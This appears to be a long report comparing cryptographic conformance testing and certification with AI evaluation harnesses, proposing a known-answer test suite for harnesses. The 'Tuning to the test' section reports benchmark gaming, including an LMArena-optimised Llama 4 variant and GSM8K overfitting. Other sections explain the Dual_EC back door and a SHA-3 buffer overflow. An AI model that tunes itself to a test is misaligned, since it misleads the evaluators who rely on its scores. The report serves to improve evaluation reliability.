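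Both methods leave the source of the randomness untested. Celi's 2019 specification lists several requirements that the AES tests don't cover, including how a product generates initialisation vectors, the values that make two encryptions of the same message look different. In AES-GCM, a widely used mode of AES, these values must never repeat under the same key, because an attacker who sees a repeat can learn about the messages and may be able to forge new ones. The tests always supply the values themselves, so a product could pass every AES-GCM test and still be insecure because it repeats them in use.

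### An error in the answer key

Expected answers can be wrong. In October 2017, according to NIST's *Validation Notes*, NIST's testing tool turned out to have an incorrect byte in its tests of one RSA signature format. The byte identifies the hash function the signer used, and the tool had the hexadecimal value 40 where the standard required 3a. The tool would presumably have failed implementations that followed the standard and passed any that used the same wrong byte.

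NIST judged that this didn't weaken the signatures, though it could stop one company's product from verifying signatures made by another's. It corrected the test but didn't revoke the earlier validations, and it recorded which value each implementation had passed with. Because the test had spread the mistake for years and real products depended on the old value, NIST still lets implementations accept it so that long-lived signatures remain usable.

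### Bugs in the SHA-3 competition

NIST chose the SHA-3 design through a public competition that ran from 2007 to 2012. Each team had to submit working code and test vectors. NIST supplied the program for generating the vectors, but the teams ran it on their own code, so the expected answers could be no more reliable than that code. Two implementations could therefore agree on every vector and still both be wrong.

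Mouha, Raunak and colleagues (2018) later went back to the competition entries with tests that need no expected answers. Each one checks a relation that must hold between two runs of the same program:

- The Bit-Contribution Test changes the message and checks that the hash changes.
- The Bit-Exclusion Test changes data just past the end of the message and checks that the hash stays the same.
- The Update Test hashes a message in pieces and checks that the result doesn't depend on where the cuts fall.

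A message can be split in too many ways to try them all, so a fourth test uses a much smaller set of combinations that finds the same faults.

The tests found bugs in 41 of the 86 reference implementations. Myerson describes two of them in *How the SHA-3 competition declared a winning hash function*. Some versions of a function called Hamsi processed only half of the message bits, so the other half could not affect the hash. JH, one of the five finalists, read bits beyond the end of some messages.

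The most serious case was BLAKE, another finalist. Programs often hash a large file in pieces by repeatedly calling a function named Update. The 256-bit version of BLAKE works on blocks of 64 bytes. If one call supplied fewer than 64 bytes and the next supplied exactly 64, the code discarded the first piece. An attacker could then alter that piece without changing the hash, though preventing this is one of a hash function's main purposes. Every BLAKE implementation in the competition had the bug, which went undiscovered for seven years.

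The competition's vectors missed it because none of them tested that sequence of calls. Most supplied the whole message at once, and the one very long message arrived in complete blocks. Even a vector with the right sequence might not have helped, because BLAKE's designers would have generated its expected answer with the faulty code. The Update Test avoids both problems, and Project Wycheproof, a collection of cryptographic tests begun at Google, later adopted the method.

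Public scrutiny did little to remove the faulty entries, although it would be hard to find code that more experts had a reason to read. *How the SHA-3 Buffer Overflow Was Found using KLEE* (Mouha, 2024) reports that these tests found bugs in 24 of the 51 first-round candidates, 5 of the 14 in the second round and 2 of the 5 finalists. The numbers are too small to show a trend, and the reviewers were mainly looking for weaknesses in the designs.

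### A message of four gigabytes

Unlike the competition entries, which were prototypes, Apple's CoreCrypto library was in use on iPhones, iPads and Macs and had passed NIST's tests. Mouha and Celi (2020), in *Extending NIST's CAVP Testing of Cryptographic Hash Function Implementations*, found that 11 of the library's 12 hash functions went into an infinite loop on messages of about $2^{32}$ bytes (4 gibibytes, or GiB) or more. Every version that held a validation at the time had the flaw.

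The loop processed as many complete blocks as it could, subtracted their size from the remaining message length, and repeated until nothing was left. But the program kept only the lowest 32 bits of that size. For a message of exactly $2^{32}$ bytes, those bits are all zero, so the program subtracted zero and started again.

Messages that large are rare in ordinary use, but an attacker could supply one. The flaw also affected algorithms built on the hash functions, including the signature method Ed25519. A program that checks the signature on a downloaded file has to hash the file before it knows whether to trust the sender, so a large file could make it hang even if the signature was invalid.

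NIST's tests couldn't have found this bug, because their longest message was 65,535 bits (about 8 kilobytes) and triggering the bug takes a message roughly half a million times longer. NIST's documentation had described short messages as adequate for finding implementation errors. The SHA-3 competition had required a test with a 1 GiB message, but the validation programme didn't adopt it. Even that message would have been four times too short, because it was meant to exceed $2^{32}$ bits and Apple's code counted bytes.

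Mouha and Celi responded with the Large Data Test. Sending gigabytes for every test would be impractical, so the server sends a short pattern and a target length, and the implementer's software repeats the pattern until the message reaches that length. In an example from Celi's SHA-3 specification, the four hexadecimal digits DE26 expand into a 5 GiB message.

Mouha reports that the test has since found bugs outside Apple, in the encryption program GnuPG and in NSS, Mozilla's cryptographic library. *ACVP SHA* (Celi, 2026) also includes it for the older SHA functions. It remains optional for SHA-3, and implementers choose among lengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 GiB. An implementer who chose only 1 and 2 GiB would still miss a bug like Apple's.

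### The same message in two pieces

Keccak won the competition and became SHA-3, and the programming languages Python and PHP included its designers' code. In October 2022, Mouha disclosed a flaw in that code that could let an attacker take over a program that hashed a specially crafted message. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The Keccak team had introduced the bug in 2011, when it changed a variable from 64 to 32 bits for its final-round entry.

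The code keeps an incomplete block in memory until more data arrives. Let $b$ be the number of bytes already waiting, $n$ the number in the new piece and $r$ the size of a block. Before adding the new data, the program checks whether it would overfill the block:

$$b + n > r.$$

This check is correct in ordinary arithmetic, but a 32-bit number returns to zero when it reaches $2^{32}$. Suppose one byte is waiting and the next piece has $2^{32} - 1$ bytes. The program calculates the sum as 0, which is smaller than the 144-byte block size in one version of SHA-3, so it treats the new data as fitting and writes 4 GiB into a space with room for 143 bytes. Depending on what is stored in the memory beyond that space, the program may crash, return a hash the attacker chose or run the attacker's code. Rearranging the check as $n > r - b$ removes the overflow.

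The Large Data Test already existed by then, but it also missed this bug. Celi requires implementers to supply the large message in a single call to Update, and the overflow happens only when data from an earlier call is already waiting. The small tests also used a single call. Real software naturally makes several calls. The signature method Ed448, for example, hashes a few short values before the message, which creates the incomplete block that the attack needs.

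Mouha and Celi proposed an Init-Update-Final Test, in which the server specifies a sequence of pieces instead of one message. In Mouha's example, the sequence is one byte followed by $2^{32} - 1$ bytes, which would crash the vulnerable code. As of April 2026, the test was not among the four test types in Celi's SHA-3 specification.

### Finding bugs without running the code

Mouha found the Keccak bug with KLEE, a symbolic execution tool, rather than with test vectors. KLEE treats inputs as unknowns and works out which values would send a program down each possible path. Mouha used it to check whether two calls to Update, with lengths $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, always leave the program's counters in the same state as one call with length $\ell_1 + \ell_2$. The Update Test uses the same idea, but this check covers every pair of lengths at once.

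KLEE found the faults in Keccak and in Apple's code in about a second each. It took five seconds to rediscover the BLAKE bug, and it also found an unreported one in Grøstl, a fourth finalist. After Mouha corrected the code, KLEE proved that the counters always agreed, in between 10 seconds and 12 minutes for each implementation.

Researchers have now found faults in the code submitted for all five finalists in the SHA-3 competition. The last fault found, in Skein, affects only messages longer than about $2^{64}$ bits, which nobody could hash in practice.

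These proofs ignore the contents of the message, so a program could pass and still calculate every hash incorrectly. Mouha also had to rewrite parts of some programs before KLEE could finish. KLEE couldn't handle block sizes that aren't powers of two, and no standard SHA-3 function uses a power of two, so the proof for Keccak and SHA-3 covers a block size of 128 bytes instead. The proofs work best alongside known-answer tests, since one ordinary test vector would expose a program that always gets the hash wrong.

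### Inputs that a program must reject

All three of these hash bugs involve valid messages. Project Wycheproof also supplies inputs that a correct program must refuse. Its creators at Google wrote vectors to show whether a library is vulnerable to published attacks. A vector can have the label "valid", "invalid" or "acceptable". The last is for cases such as outdated formats, where reasonable implementers may differ, so not every disagreement counts as a bug.

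A flaw in Java shows why such vectors are necessary. A signature in ECDSA, a common signature method, consists of two numbers, and the standard requires a program to reject it if either is zero. Some versions of Java omitted this check and accepted a pair of zeros as anyone's signature on any message, until Oracle fixed the problem in 2022. Tests with only valid inputs would have missed the flaw, because these versions correctly accepted genuine signatures. Random damage to a valid signature would almost never turn both numbers into zero, so a tester has to know that zero is a special case. Wycheproof's vectors include it.

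When Google announced the project in December 2016, it had more than 80 test cases, which had uncovered over 40 security bugs. Finding that many bugs with so few cases suggests that a vector based on a known mistake is far more useful than a random one. These figures don't give a failure rate, because Google didn't say how many implementations had passed, and several cases can reveal the same bug. The count also can't include attacks that nobody had thought of.

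Wycheproof has since added vectors for ML-KEM and for ML-DSA, a signature method that should also withstand quantum computers. New algorithms need these tests because few programmers have experience with their special cases. A test suite for ML-DSA in the Linux kernel gives an idea of what they involve. For each of the algorithm's three security levels, it has one valid signature and several kinds of invalid input:

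- a signature, message or public key of the wrong length
- numbers in the signature that are outside the permitted range
- an incorrectly encoded "hint", a part of the signature that helps the verifier
- a single flipped bit in the signature, message or public key

A program that skipped the range check would still accept every genuine signature, just as Java did.

Mouha and Celi suggested that NIST's programme similarly turn published vulnerabilities into permanent tests. A company that learns of a flaw in its own library has good reason to add a test for it, but its competitors may never check for the same mistake. If the test were part of validation, they would all have to check for it.

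### How much a pass shows

If an implementation answers 100,000 random test cases correctly, then by a standard statistical rule the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about $3/100{,}000$, or 0.003%, of inputs drawn in the same way. This protects well against accidents but much less against an attacker, who chooses inputs deliberately and needs only one that fails.

The words "in the same way" also limit the guarantee, which does not cover longer messages, messages that arrive in pieces or malformed signatures if the tests included none of these. Apple's library could have passed any number of tests with messages under 8 kilobytes. Once someone thought to try 4 GiB, a single test revealed the bug. A single test also revealed the Keccak bug when the message came in two pieces.

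The implementer also influences what the tests cover by declaring which capabilities its implementation supports. A company that declares support only for short messages won't be tested on long ones, even if its customers hash large files every day. A buyer who knows only that the product passed can't tell whether the tests covered the intended use, but NIST's public validation list records the details of what each implementation passed, so the buyer can check there.

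## What does certification add to testing, and does AI evaluation have any?

When a cryptographic product passes its known-answer tests, a buyer still needs to know who ran them, whether the tests covered the version on sale, and whether it has changed since. To answer these questions, an authorised body can certify the product, which means formally stating that a named version passed specified tests.

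US federal buyers look for a certificate from the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs with the Canadian government. A module is the software library, chip or device that contains the algorithms. Besides passing NIST's algorithm tests, a module must meet FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for cryptographic modules. The standard covers properties that test vectors cannot check, such as how the module stores and erases keys, what each kind of user may do and, at the higher security levels, how well the hardware resists tampering.

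### From the laboratory to the certificate

The company chooses and pays a laboratory that NIST has accredited. NIST's *Modules In Process* describes the steps that follow:

1. The laboratory tests the module and its documentation against a published list of requirements.
2. It sends the results to the programme with a signed recommendation to validate the module.
3. The programme collects any fee and makes a quick check, after which the laboratory may have to correct the submission.
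4. Reviewers read the documents and send comments to the laboratory, which replies and sometimes does more testing.
5. After a final review, the programme assigns a certificate number and publishes the validation.

The second reading matters because the company did not choose the people who do it.

A certificate covers only what was tested. NIST's entry for a validated algorithm names the vendor, the implementation, the date and the operating environment, which is the system the laboratory tested it on. A vendor may claim that its module works equally well on another system, but NIST doesn't vouch for that. The same precision would matter for evaluation harnesses. Llama-2-7B got very different TriviaQA scores with two inference libraries, and a certificate that named only lm-evaluation-harness would have covered both.

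If the company changes anything that affects security, it needs a new validation. FIPS 140-3 also requires modules to test themselves. Before a module does any work, it checks that its code is unaltered, and before it first uses an algorithm, it runs a stored known-answer test. A damaged or modified copy should therefore fail to run, even years after the laboratory finished its testing.

Companies put up with this because US agencies may not use unvalidated cryptography to protect sensitive information. Validations also expire, normally after five years. Under NIST's transition rules, agencies could accept modules validated to the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, until September 21, 2026. Since then, agencies may use those modules only in existing systems.

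### Queues and late patches

ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* puts the cost of certifying a module at more than $200,000 and the time at 18 to 30 months. It also describes a wait of almost two years before review begins, which is out of date. The number of modules in process has fallen since the summer:

| Date | Modules in process |
|---|---|
| September 24, 2025 | 236 |
| July 24, 2026 | 244 |
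| August 10, 2026 | 217 |
| November 20, 2026 | 183 |

The first figure comes from Lawlor's (2025) talk to OpenSSL developers. The next two come from sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) and sec-certs' later snapshot, and the last comes from NIST's *Modules In Process List*.

Of the 173 modules that NIST named in November, only 13 were waiting for a reviewer. Nine of those had waited less than a month, and the other four, all SK hynix SSDs, had waited since 2025. Another 74 were under review, and 68 were in the comment stage, with reviewers' comments still being resolved. So the wait for a reviewer is now usually short, but the review itself still takes months. SafeLogic submitted a module on May 19 (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*), and it was still in the comment stage six months later. An Intel module that reached the final stage in May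 2026 had by then spent 341 days on the list, 250 of them waiting for a reviewer (sec-certs, *FIPS 140 MIP entry*). These figures exclude the laboratory's own work.

The backlog has also led to less rigorous reviews. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* reports that only 19 modules had completed validation under the new standard about two years after submissions opened. In 2024 the programme began issuing interim certificates, which lasted two years instead of five. *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*, by the testing laboratory atsec, says these certificates offered less assurance because the reviews were less rigorous. atsec thought the queue had much improved by the end of 2024, but Lawlor said in 2025 that the interim certificates had not shortened waits significantly. Lawlor also estimated that about 15 people staffed the whole programme. Celi, Calis and colleagues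 (2026) describe a NIST project to automate more of the process.

The most serious drawback is that security patches arrive late. When someone finds a flaw in a validated module, the vendor can usually fix it in days, but the fixed version has no certificate yet. An agency then has to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version that doesn't meet its purchasing rules. Harnesses would have this problem all the time, because Inspect and lm-evaluation-harness release new versions far more often than every six months. A process this slow would mostly certify versions that evaluators had stopped using.

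### Certified and insecure

In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator. The generator uses two fixed public points, $P$ and $Q$, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on the curve by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is infeasible. The generator keeps a secret number $s$. At each step it outputs most of the bits of the horizontal coordinate of $sQ$, then replaces $s$ with the horizontal coordinate of $sP$.

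Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out the danger in 2007. Whoever chose the points could have picked them so that $P = dQ$ for some number $d$ that they kept to themselves. They could then take the point behind one output and calculate

$$d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,$$

which gives them the next secret number and every output after it. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, so the attacker has to try at most 65,536 possibilities. The standard's points came from the US National Security Agency. In 2013, after newspapers reported on leaked documents suggesting that the agency had planted a back door, NIST advised against using the generator, and it withdrew it the following year. Nobody has publicly proved that the agency knows $d$.

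No conformance test could have caught this, because the flaw was in the standard itself. Certification confirmed that products followed the standard. Given the same starting value, every correct implementation produces the same numbers, which are equally predictable to anyone who knows $d$. A harness that correctly implements a benchmark's poor refusal detector would also pass a conformance test.

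The version of Dual_EC_DRBG in OpenSSL's validated module had a different defect. It worked under test conditions and passed the official tests, but it didn't work at all in ordinary use. Nobody noticed until December 2013, presumably because nobody had used it. OpenSSL's developers chose not to repair it, partly because changing a validated module was expensive.

ROCA, a weakness that researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic disclosed in 2017, involved a sound standard but a poor shortcut. An RSA key depends on two large secret primes, which should be unpredictable. To find primes quickly on small chips, a library from the chip company Infineon considered only numbers of the form

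$$p = kM + (65537^a \bmod M),$$

where $M$ is the product of the first several dozen primes and only $k$ and $a$ vary. For the shortest keys, each prime had 256 bits but only about 99 bits of randomness. The researchers estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would cost $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing time. Estonia had to replace the keys on about 750,000 identity cards. Products with the flaw had been on the market since at least 2012, and some had certificates under FIPS 140-2 and under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products.

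Each key worked correctly, so testing keys one at a time could not reveal the fault, which showed only in how the keys were distributed. Dividing one of these primes by 11 always leaves a remainder of 1 or 10, whereas ordinary large primes leave all ten possible remainders about equally often. One ordinary prime has a 20% chance of fitting this pattern, but the chance that ten in a row fit it is about one in ten million ($0.2^{10}$). A tester who had thought to look for the pattern could therefore have detected the flaw with a handful of keys.

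Certification can introduce a fault. In 2019 the security-key maker Yubico found that the first random values its FIPS-series keys produced after each start-up were partly predictable. The self-tests that FIPS requires had left data in the memory that held the random values. Yubico's non-FIPS keys didn't have the flaw.

### MLPerf: a reference model and suspicious competitors

The industry consortium MLCommons already runs an AI benchmark with compulsory compliance tests, MLPerf, though it measures speed. Hardware companies enter it to show how fast their systems can train or run AI models. They write their own optimised code, so they could gain speed by sacrificing accuracy.

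In the "closed" division for running models, a company must use a model equivalent to the one in the reference implementation, and for most tasks that model must reach at least 99% of the reference accuracy. The reference version of ResNet-50, an image classifier, gets 76.46% of its test images right, so an entry needs at least 75.70%. MLCommons publishes this equivalence margin, which has only a lower limit, before anyone submits.

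A company could still run an accurate model for the accuracy check and a faster, less accurate one for the speed test. To prevent this, MLPerf samples answers during the speed test and compares them with those from the accuracy check. Another test sends the same input repeatedly. If the system gets much faster, it is probably reusing stored answers. All entrants must use the same unmodified program to send the requests and time the replies.

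After that, the entrants inspect each other's code and results. In the first round for running models, in 2019, this review found about 40 problems in roughly 180 closed-division results, and MLCommons published 166. Competitors have the knowledge and the motive to find faults that a paid laboratory might miss. Such reviewers would be harder to find for harnesses, because most harnesses are free and their maintainers would gain little by exposing each other's mistakes.

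MLPerf also has an easier problem, because it supplies the scoring code and uses it to test entrants' systems. A scheme for evaluation harnesses would have to test the scoring code itself.

### Proficiency testing and the z-score

Chemical and medical laboratories have long had to show that their measurements agree despite using different equipment. They do this through proficiency tests. An organiser sends every laboratory a portion of the same sample, such as water containing lead, and each laboratory measures it by its usual method without knowing the answer. The international standard ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the organisers, and its companion, ISO 13528, covers the statistics.

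The usual measure is the z-score:

$$z = \frac{x - x_{\text{pt}}}{\sigma_{\text{pt}}}.$$

Here $x$ is the laboratory's result, $x_{\text{pt}}$ is the value the organiser treats as correct, and $\sigma_{\text{pt}}$ is the amount of variation the organiser considers acceptable. A z-score from −2 to 2 is satisfactory. An absolute value between 2 and 3 is a warning, and one of 3 or more calls for action.

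Suppose five laboratories run the same benchmark on the same model. The organiser has set $\sigma_{\text{pt}}$ at 2 points in advance and uses the median score, 80.2%, as the assigned value. The last column shows what would happen if the organiser instead used the ordinary mean and standard deviation of the five results:

| Laboratory | Score (%) | z, with σ fixed at 2 | z, from the results' own mean and spread |
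|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 80.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| C | 79.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| D | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| E | 72.0 | −4.1 | −1.8 |

Laboratory E clearly fails under the fixed standard but passes when the standard is the spread of the results, because its own error inflates that spread. It would pass however large its error was, because with $n$ results no z-score calculated this way can exceed $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1.79 for five laboratories. Organisers avoid this by setting the acceptable variation in advance or by using statistics that outliers barely affect.

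The median can also be wrong if most participants make the same mistake. If A to D all used the same faulty extraction rule and only E graded correctly, E would still fail. Organisers don't need a consensus when they know the true value, for example because they added a measured amount of lead to the water.

A proficiency test needs no specification of the method, which makes it attractive for AI evaluation, where specifications often don't exist. It also checks the staff and their settings as well as the software. But it shows only that a laboratory's results disagree, so someone then has to find out why. The three institutes' 2024 pilot was much like an informal proficiency test. The international network's later exercise on agents also focused on the method. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the exercise's main aim as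 improving testing rather than ranking models.

### AI evaluation at the end of 2026

The main US guide, NIST AI 800-2, is voluntary and still a draft. NIST published it on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31, but the updates page of NIST's AI centre, CAISI, had no final version by early December. In August NIST issued another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which helps organisations design assessments around their own goals, so it will not make their scores more comparable.

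The centre has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI before federal agencies buy it. Procurement rules make cryptographic certification work, so the agreement could eventually create demand for tested harnesses, though for now it concerns the models themselves.

In its best-practice document, completed in July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to number each version of an evaluation, keep full logs of the model and any judge, and record the exact version of the code. It also recommends using established software such as Inspect or Moonshot, rather than custom code, to reduce the risk of errors. That is sensible, but the GSM8K gap of 2024 arose between institutes using those two packages.

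The document comes closest to a test where it advises evaluators to check early results against the developer's published scores, in case a host is serving a degraded version of the model. It suggests doing this on the exploratory set, for which it gives 2 to 5 items as an example size. So few items can't show much. If a model should score 80% but a fault has reduced it to 60%, the chance that it still gets at least four of five items right is

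$$5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.34.$$

The evaluator would therefore miss a 20-point fault about a third of the time, even if they treated three out of five as a warning. A few hundred items would make this a much better check.

The EU has the strongest requirement on paper. The Safety and Security Chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, applies to developers of the most capable models if they sign up to it. As the International Network notes, an appendix requires their evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result isn't caused by flaws in the method), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) proposed these three criteria and a fourth, portability, before the Code was finished.

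A harness that cut off a model's answers would fail the first criterion, but the Code sets no test that would reveal the fault, so the developer or an outside evaluator would have to notice it. Signing the Code is also optional. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) says developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against them since August 2, 2026.

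MLCommons takes another approach with AILuminate, a safety benchmark it launched in December 2024, by running the official test itself. The first version had about 24,000 prompts, half of them hidden from developers, covering 12 kinds of hazard. Judge models assess the replies, and the system receives one of five grades, from "poor" to "excellent", mostly by comparison with reference models. Two harnesses can't disagree about an official grade under this arrangement, but an error in MLCommons' harness would affect every grade, and there is no second implementation to reveal it.

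Accreditation of firms that test AI systems has only just begun. In Singapore, AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* will accredit firms for 12 months after checking their finances, track record and technical competence. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reported in May that the programme would launch by the third quarter of the year. The cybersecurity body CREST started a similar scheme in August for firms that test the security of AI systems. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) says the scheme assesses their methods, tools and quality controls. In Britain, UKAS, the national accreditation body, is preparing to accredit organisations that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. That standard covers how a company manages its AI work, so it has even less to do with whether a score is accurate.

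| Document or scheme | Force | Must a harness pass a test? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | No, it recommends practices |
| International Network's best practice | Advice | No, it advises records and a comparison with published scores |
| EU Code of Practice | Binding on signatories | No set test, but results must be valid and reproducible |
| AILuminate | Voluntary benchmark | No, MLCommons uses its own harness |
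| Singapore's tester accreditation | Voluntary | None announced; it assesses the firm |
| CREST's AI testing accreditation | Voluntary | None announced; it assesses the firm and its tools |

An accredited firm could therefore follow all of this advice and still use a harness that has never passed a known-answer test.

### Tuning to the test

A valuable certificate gives companies a reason to cheat on the test. In the best-known case, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Regulators had certified the cars for years before researchers with portable equipment measured much higher emissions on the road. The EU has since added road tests to its approval process.

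AI developers can tune a model to a test in a similar way. In April 2025 Meta advertised that a Llama 4 model ranked second on LMArena, where people vote on which of two replies they prefer. That model was an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation. The version the public could download ranked around 32nd. Cryptography's rule that a certificate covers only a named version addresses this kind of substitution.

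The usual defence against tuning to known questions is to keep the questions secret. NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme that tests models on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety, uses blind data and common scoring (Defense One, 2026). Secret questions can also reveal tuning. When the data company Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new problems in the style of GSM8K, some models scored up to 8 points lower on them than on the public set, while the leading models showed little difference.

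Secret test questions become less secret with use, though, because an evaluator testing a closed model has to send them to the developer's servers. NIST's randomly generated algorithm tests don't have this problem, because a computer can work out the right answer for any new input. Evaluators could also generate new tests of a harness's answer extraction this way, but people have to write the questions about dangerous behaviour and often have to judge the answers.

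### Choosing a lenient laboratory

A laboratory has a reason to report favorable results when its customers choose and pay it. The best evidence on this is *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), which describes an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Under the normal system, auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

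For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, repeated some of their measurements and later paid bonuses for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

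Cryptographic certification uses some of these safeguards. NIST accredits the laboratories and reads every report, but companies still choose and pay the laboratory. NIST's review also causes much of the delay, and the programme relaxed it in 2024 to shorten the queue.

The schemes for AI have fewer safeguards so far. Under the EU Code, developers must generally use independent outside evaluators. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes exemptions for models that are "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, and for developers who can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer appoints the evaluator, as the factories in Gujarat did. Singapore's programme offers to introduce accredited firms to potential customers, who choose among them. Neither scheme assigns evaluators at random or pays them from a common fund.

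## How would a known-answer suite for a harness be built?

A known-answer test needs the same output every time, which a live language model doesn't provide. Testers can replace the model with a script that returns fixed outputs. The rest of the harness is ordinary software, so it should then give the same result on every run.

Scripted models already exist. The *Technical Contribution Guide* for Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made evaluations for Inspect, tells contributors to test their code with a scripted model called mockllm. It also tells them to fake replies from outside services and from the isolated machines that agents work on. EvalScope, another harness, has a similar mock model, described in *Custom Model Evaluation*, and Pydantic's agent framework has one that can call tools.

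Each project uses these tools to test its own code, so the tests can't show that two harnesses agree. There seems to be no suite shared across harnesses. The five-layer suite below is therefore a proposal. Its items, outputs and rules are invented, but the tools and standards credited to named projects are real.

| Layer | What the tester supplies | What the harness must return |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | An item and the settings | The exact request it would send to the model |
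| Option probabilities | Recorded probabilities for each option | The chosen option |
| Written reply | A recorded reply | The extracted answer and the item's score |
| Agent session | A script of messages and tool calls | The final outcome |
| Headline score | A list of item results | The reported score and the counts behind it |

Testing the layers separately shows where a fault is. It also stops one fault from hiding another, because each layer starts from a correct input even if the previous layer is faulty.

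### From an item to the exact prompt

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) shows how detailed a specification for this layer has to be. They wrote the standard for ten multiple-choice benchmarks after finding that published scores for the same model differed widely. For example, Hugging Face's leaderboard listed Llama-3-8B at 60.2% on the harder set of ARC science questions, while Meta's documentation listed it at 78.6%.

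OLMES specifies the wording of the prompt, five worked examples for each benchmark, and the space before each option letter. Most models' tokenizers treat a letter at the start of a line as a different token from the same letter after a space. With the added space, the "B" in the list of options is the same token as the "B" that follows "Answer:".

The bleach question from the invented safety benchmark can serve as a test vector. In the OLMES format, the prompt begins "Question: Which of these", lists the four options on lines that start with a space, and ends with "Answer:". The known answer is that whole string, together with the settings the harness should send, such as a temperature of 0 and a limit of 1,024 tokens. A harness that leaves out the spaces before the options returns a string four characters too short.

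Four missing spaces are easy to overlook, so the tester can compare hashes of the prompts, because even a small difference in the text produces a visibly different hash. The suite should also include the full text, because a hash doesn't show a developer where the mistake is. It could also include the text before and after the harness adds chat formatting, much as NIST publishes the intermediate values of an AES encryption.

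This layer also has to cover which items the harness selects. When a benchmark has more than 1,500 items, OLMES draws 1,000 of them with a fixed random seed. The vector should list the selected items, because the seed alone isn't enough, as the Entity-Matching rerun showed.

### From option probabilities to an answer

A harness that scores by log-probability may correct for the length of each option. Gu and colleagues compare four rules: no correction, dividing by the number of tokens, dividing by the number of characters, and subtracting the log-probability the option gets when the prompt is only "Answer:". The last rule measures how much the question raises the option's probability.

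A single vector can tell all four rules apart. The options here are made up, since no model will read them:

| Option | Log-probability | Tokens | Characters | Log-probability without the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −7.0 | 3 | 14 | −13.0 |
| B | −8.0 | 8 | 16 | −9.0 |
| C | −6.0 | 3 | 24 | −8.0 |
| D | −4.0 | 1 | 5 | −4.5 |

With no correction, the harness should choose D (−4.0). Dividing by tokens gives B (−1.0), and dividing by characters gives C (−0.25). Subtracting the log-probability without the question gives A, because the question raises its log-probability by 6.0. If a harness should divide by characters but returns B, the developer knows it is dividing by tokens.

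OLMES assigns each benchmark a rule for this kind of scoring. For MMLU, it adjusts for the answer's length in characters. For BoolQ, a yes-or-no benchmark, it makes no correction, and for the harder ARC set, it compares the answer's probability with and without the question. Gu and colleagues tested the rules on 15 models and found that the assigned rule generally did about as well as the best one for each model.

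A written rule can still leave gaps. "Divide by characters" doesn't settle whether the space before an option counts, and few benchmark descriptions explain how to handle a tie between two options. A test vector with a tie would force the specification's writers to decide how to score it.

### Eight replies to one question

Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends testing text patterns on awkward cases. Here are eight such cases for the bleach question, whose correct answer is B, with the sentence of the specification that justifies each result:

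| | Recorded reply | Expected answer | Score | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | 1 | A capital letter from A to D standing alone is an answer. |
| 2 | (B) | B | 1 | Ignore punctuation around the letter. |
| 3 | B, not C | B | 1 | Ignore a letter that directly follows "not". |
| 4 | I can't help with that. | none | 0 | A reply with no answer scores 0, even if it is a refusal. |
| 5 | (empty) | empty | 0 | An empty reply scores 0, and the harness records it as empty. |
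| 6 | A is only salt, so the answer must be | truncated | 0 | A reply that reached the token limit scores 0, whatever letters it contains. |
| 7 | B or D | several | 0 | Two different answers score 0. |
| 8 | Ammonia-based glass cleaner | B | 1 | The full text of an option counts as its letter. |

Another benchmark's creators could reasonably choose different rules, such as rerunning truncated replies or reporting refusals separately, but they need to write their choices down for the test.

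The next table shows what three simpler extraction rules would return for the same replies:

| | Specification | Whole reply must be a letter | First letter | Last letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | B |
| 2 | B | none | B | B |
| 3 | B | none | B | C |
| 4 | none | none | none | none |
| 5 | empty | none | none | none |
| 6 | truncated | none | A | A |
| 7 | several | none | B | D |
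| 8 | B | none | none | none |
| Score | 50% | 12.5% | 50% | 25% |

The first-letter rule gets the same overall score as the specification, but it wrongly accepts "B or D" and wrongly rejects the full text of the correct option. It also extracts A from the truncated reply. That mistake doesn't affect the score here, because A is wrong, but it would earn an undeserved point on an item whose answer is A. The suite should therefore compare the extracted answer for each vector as well as the score.

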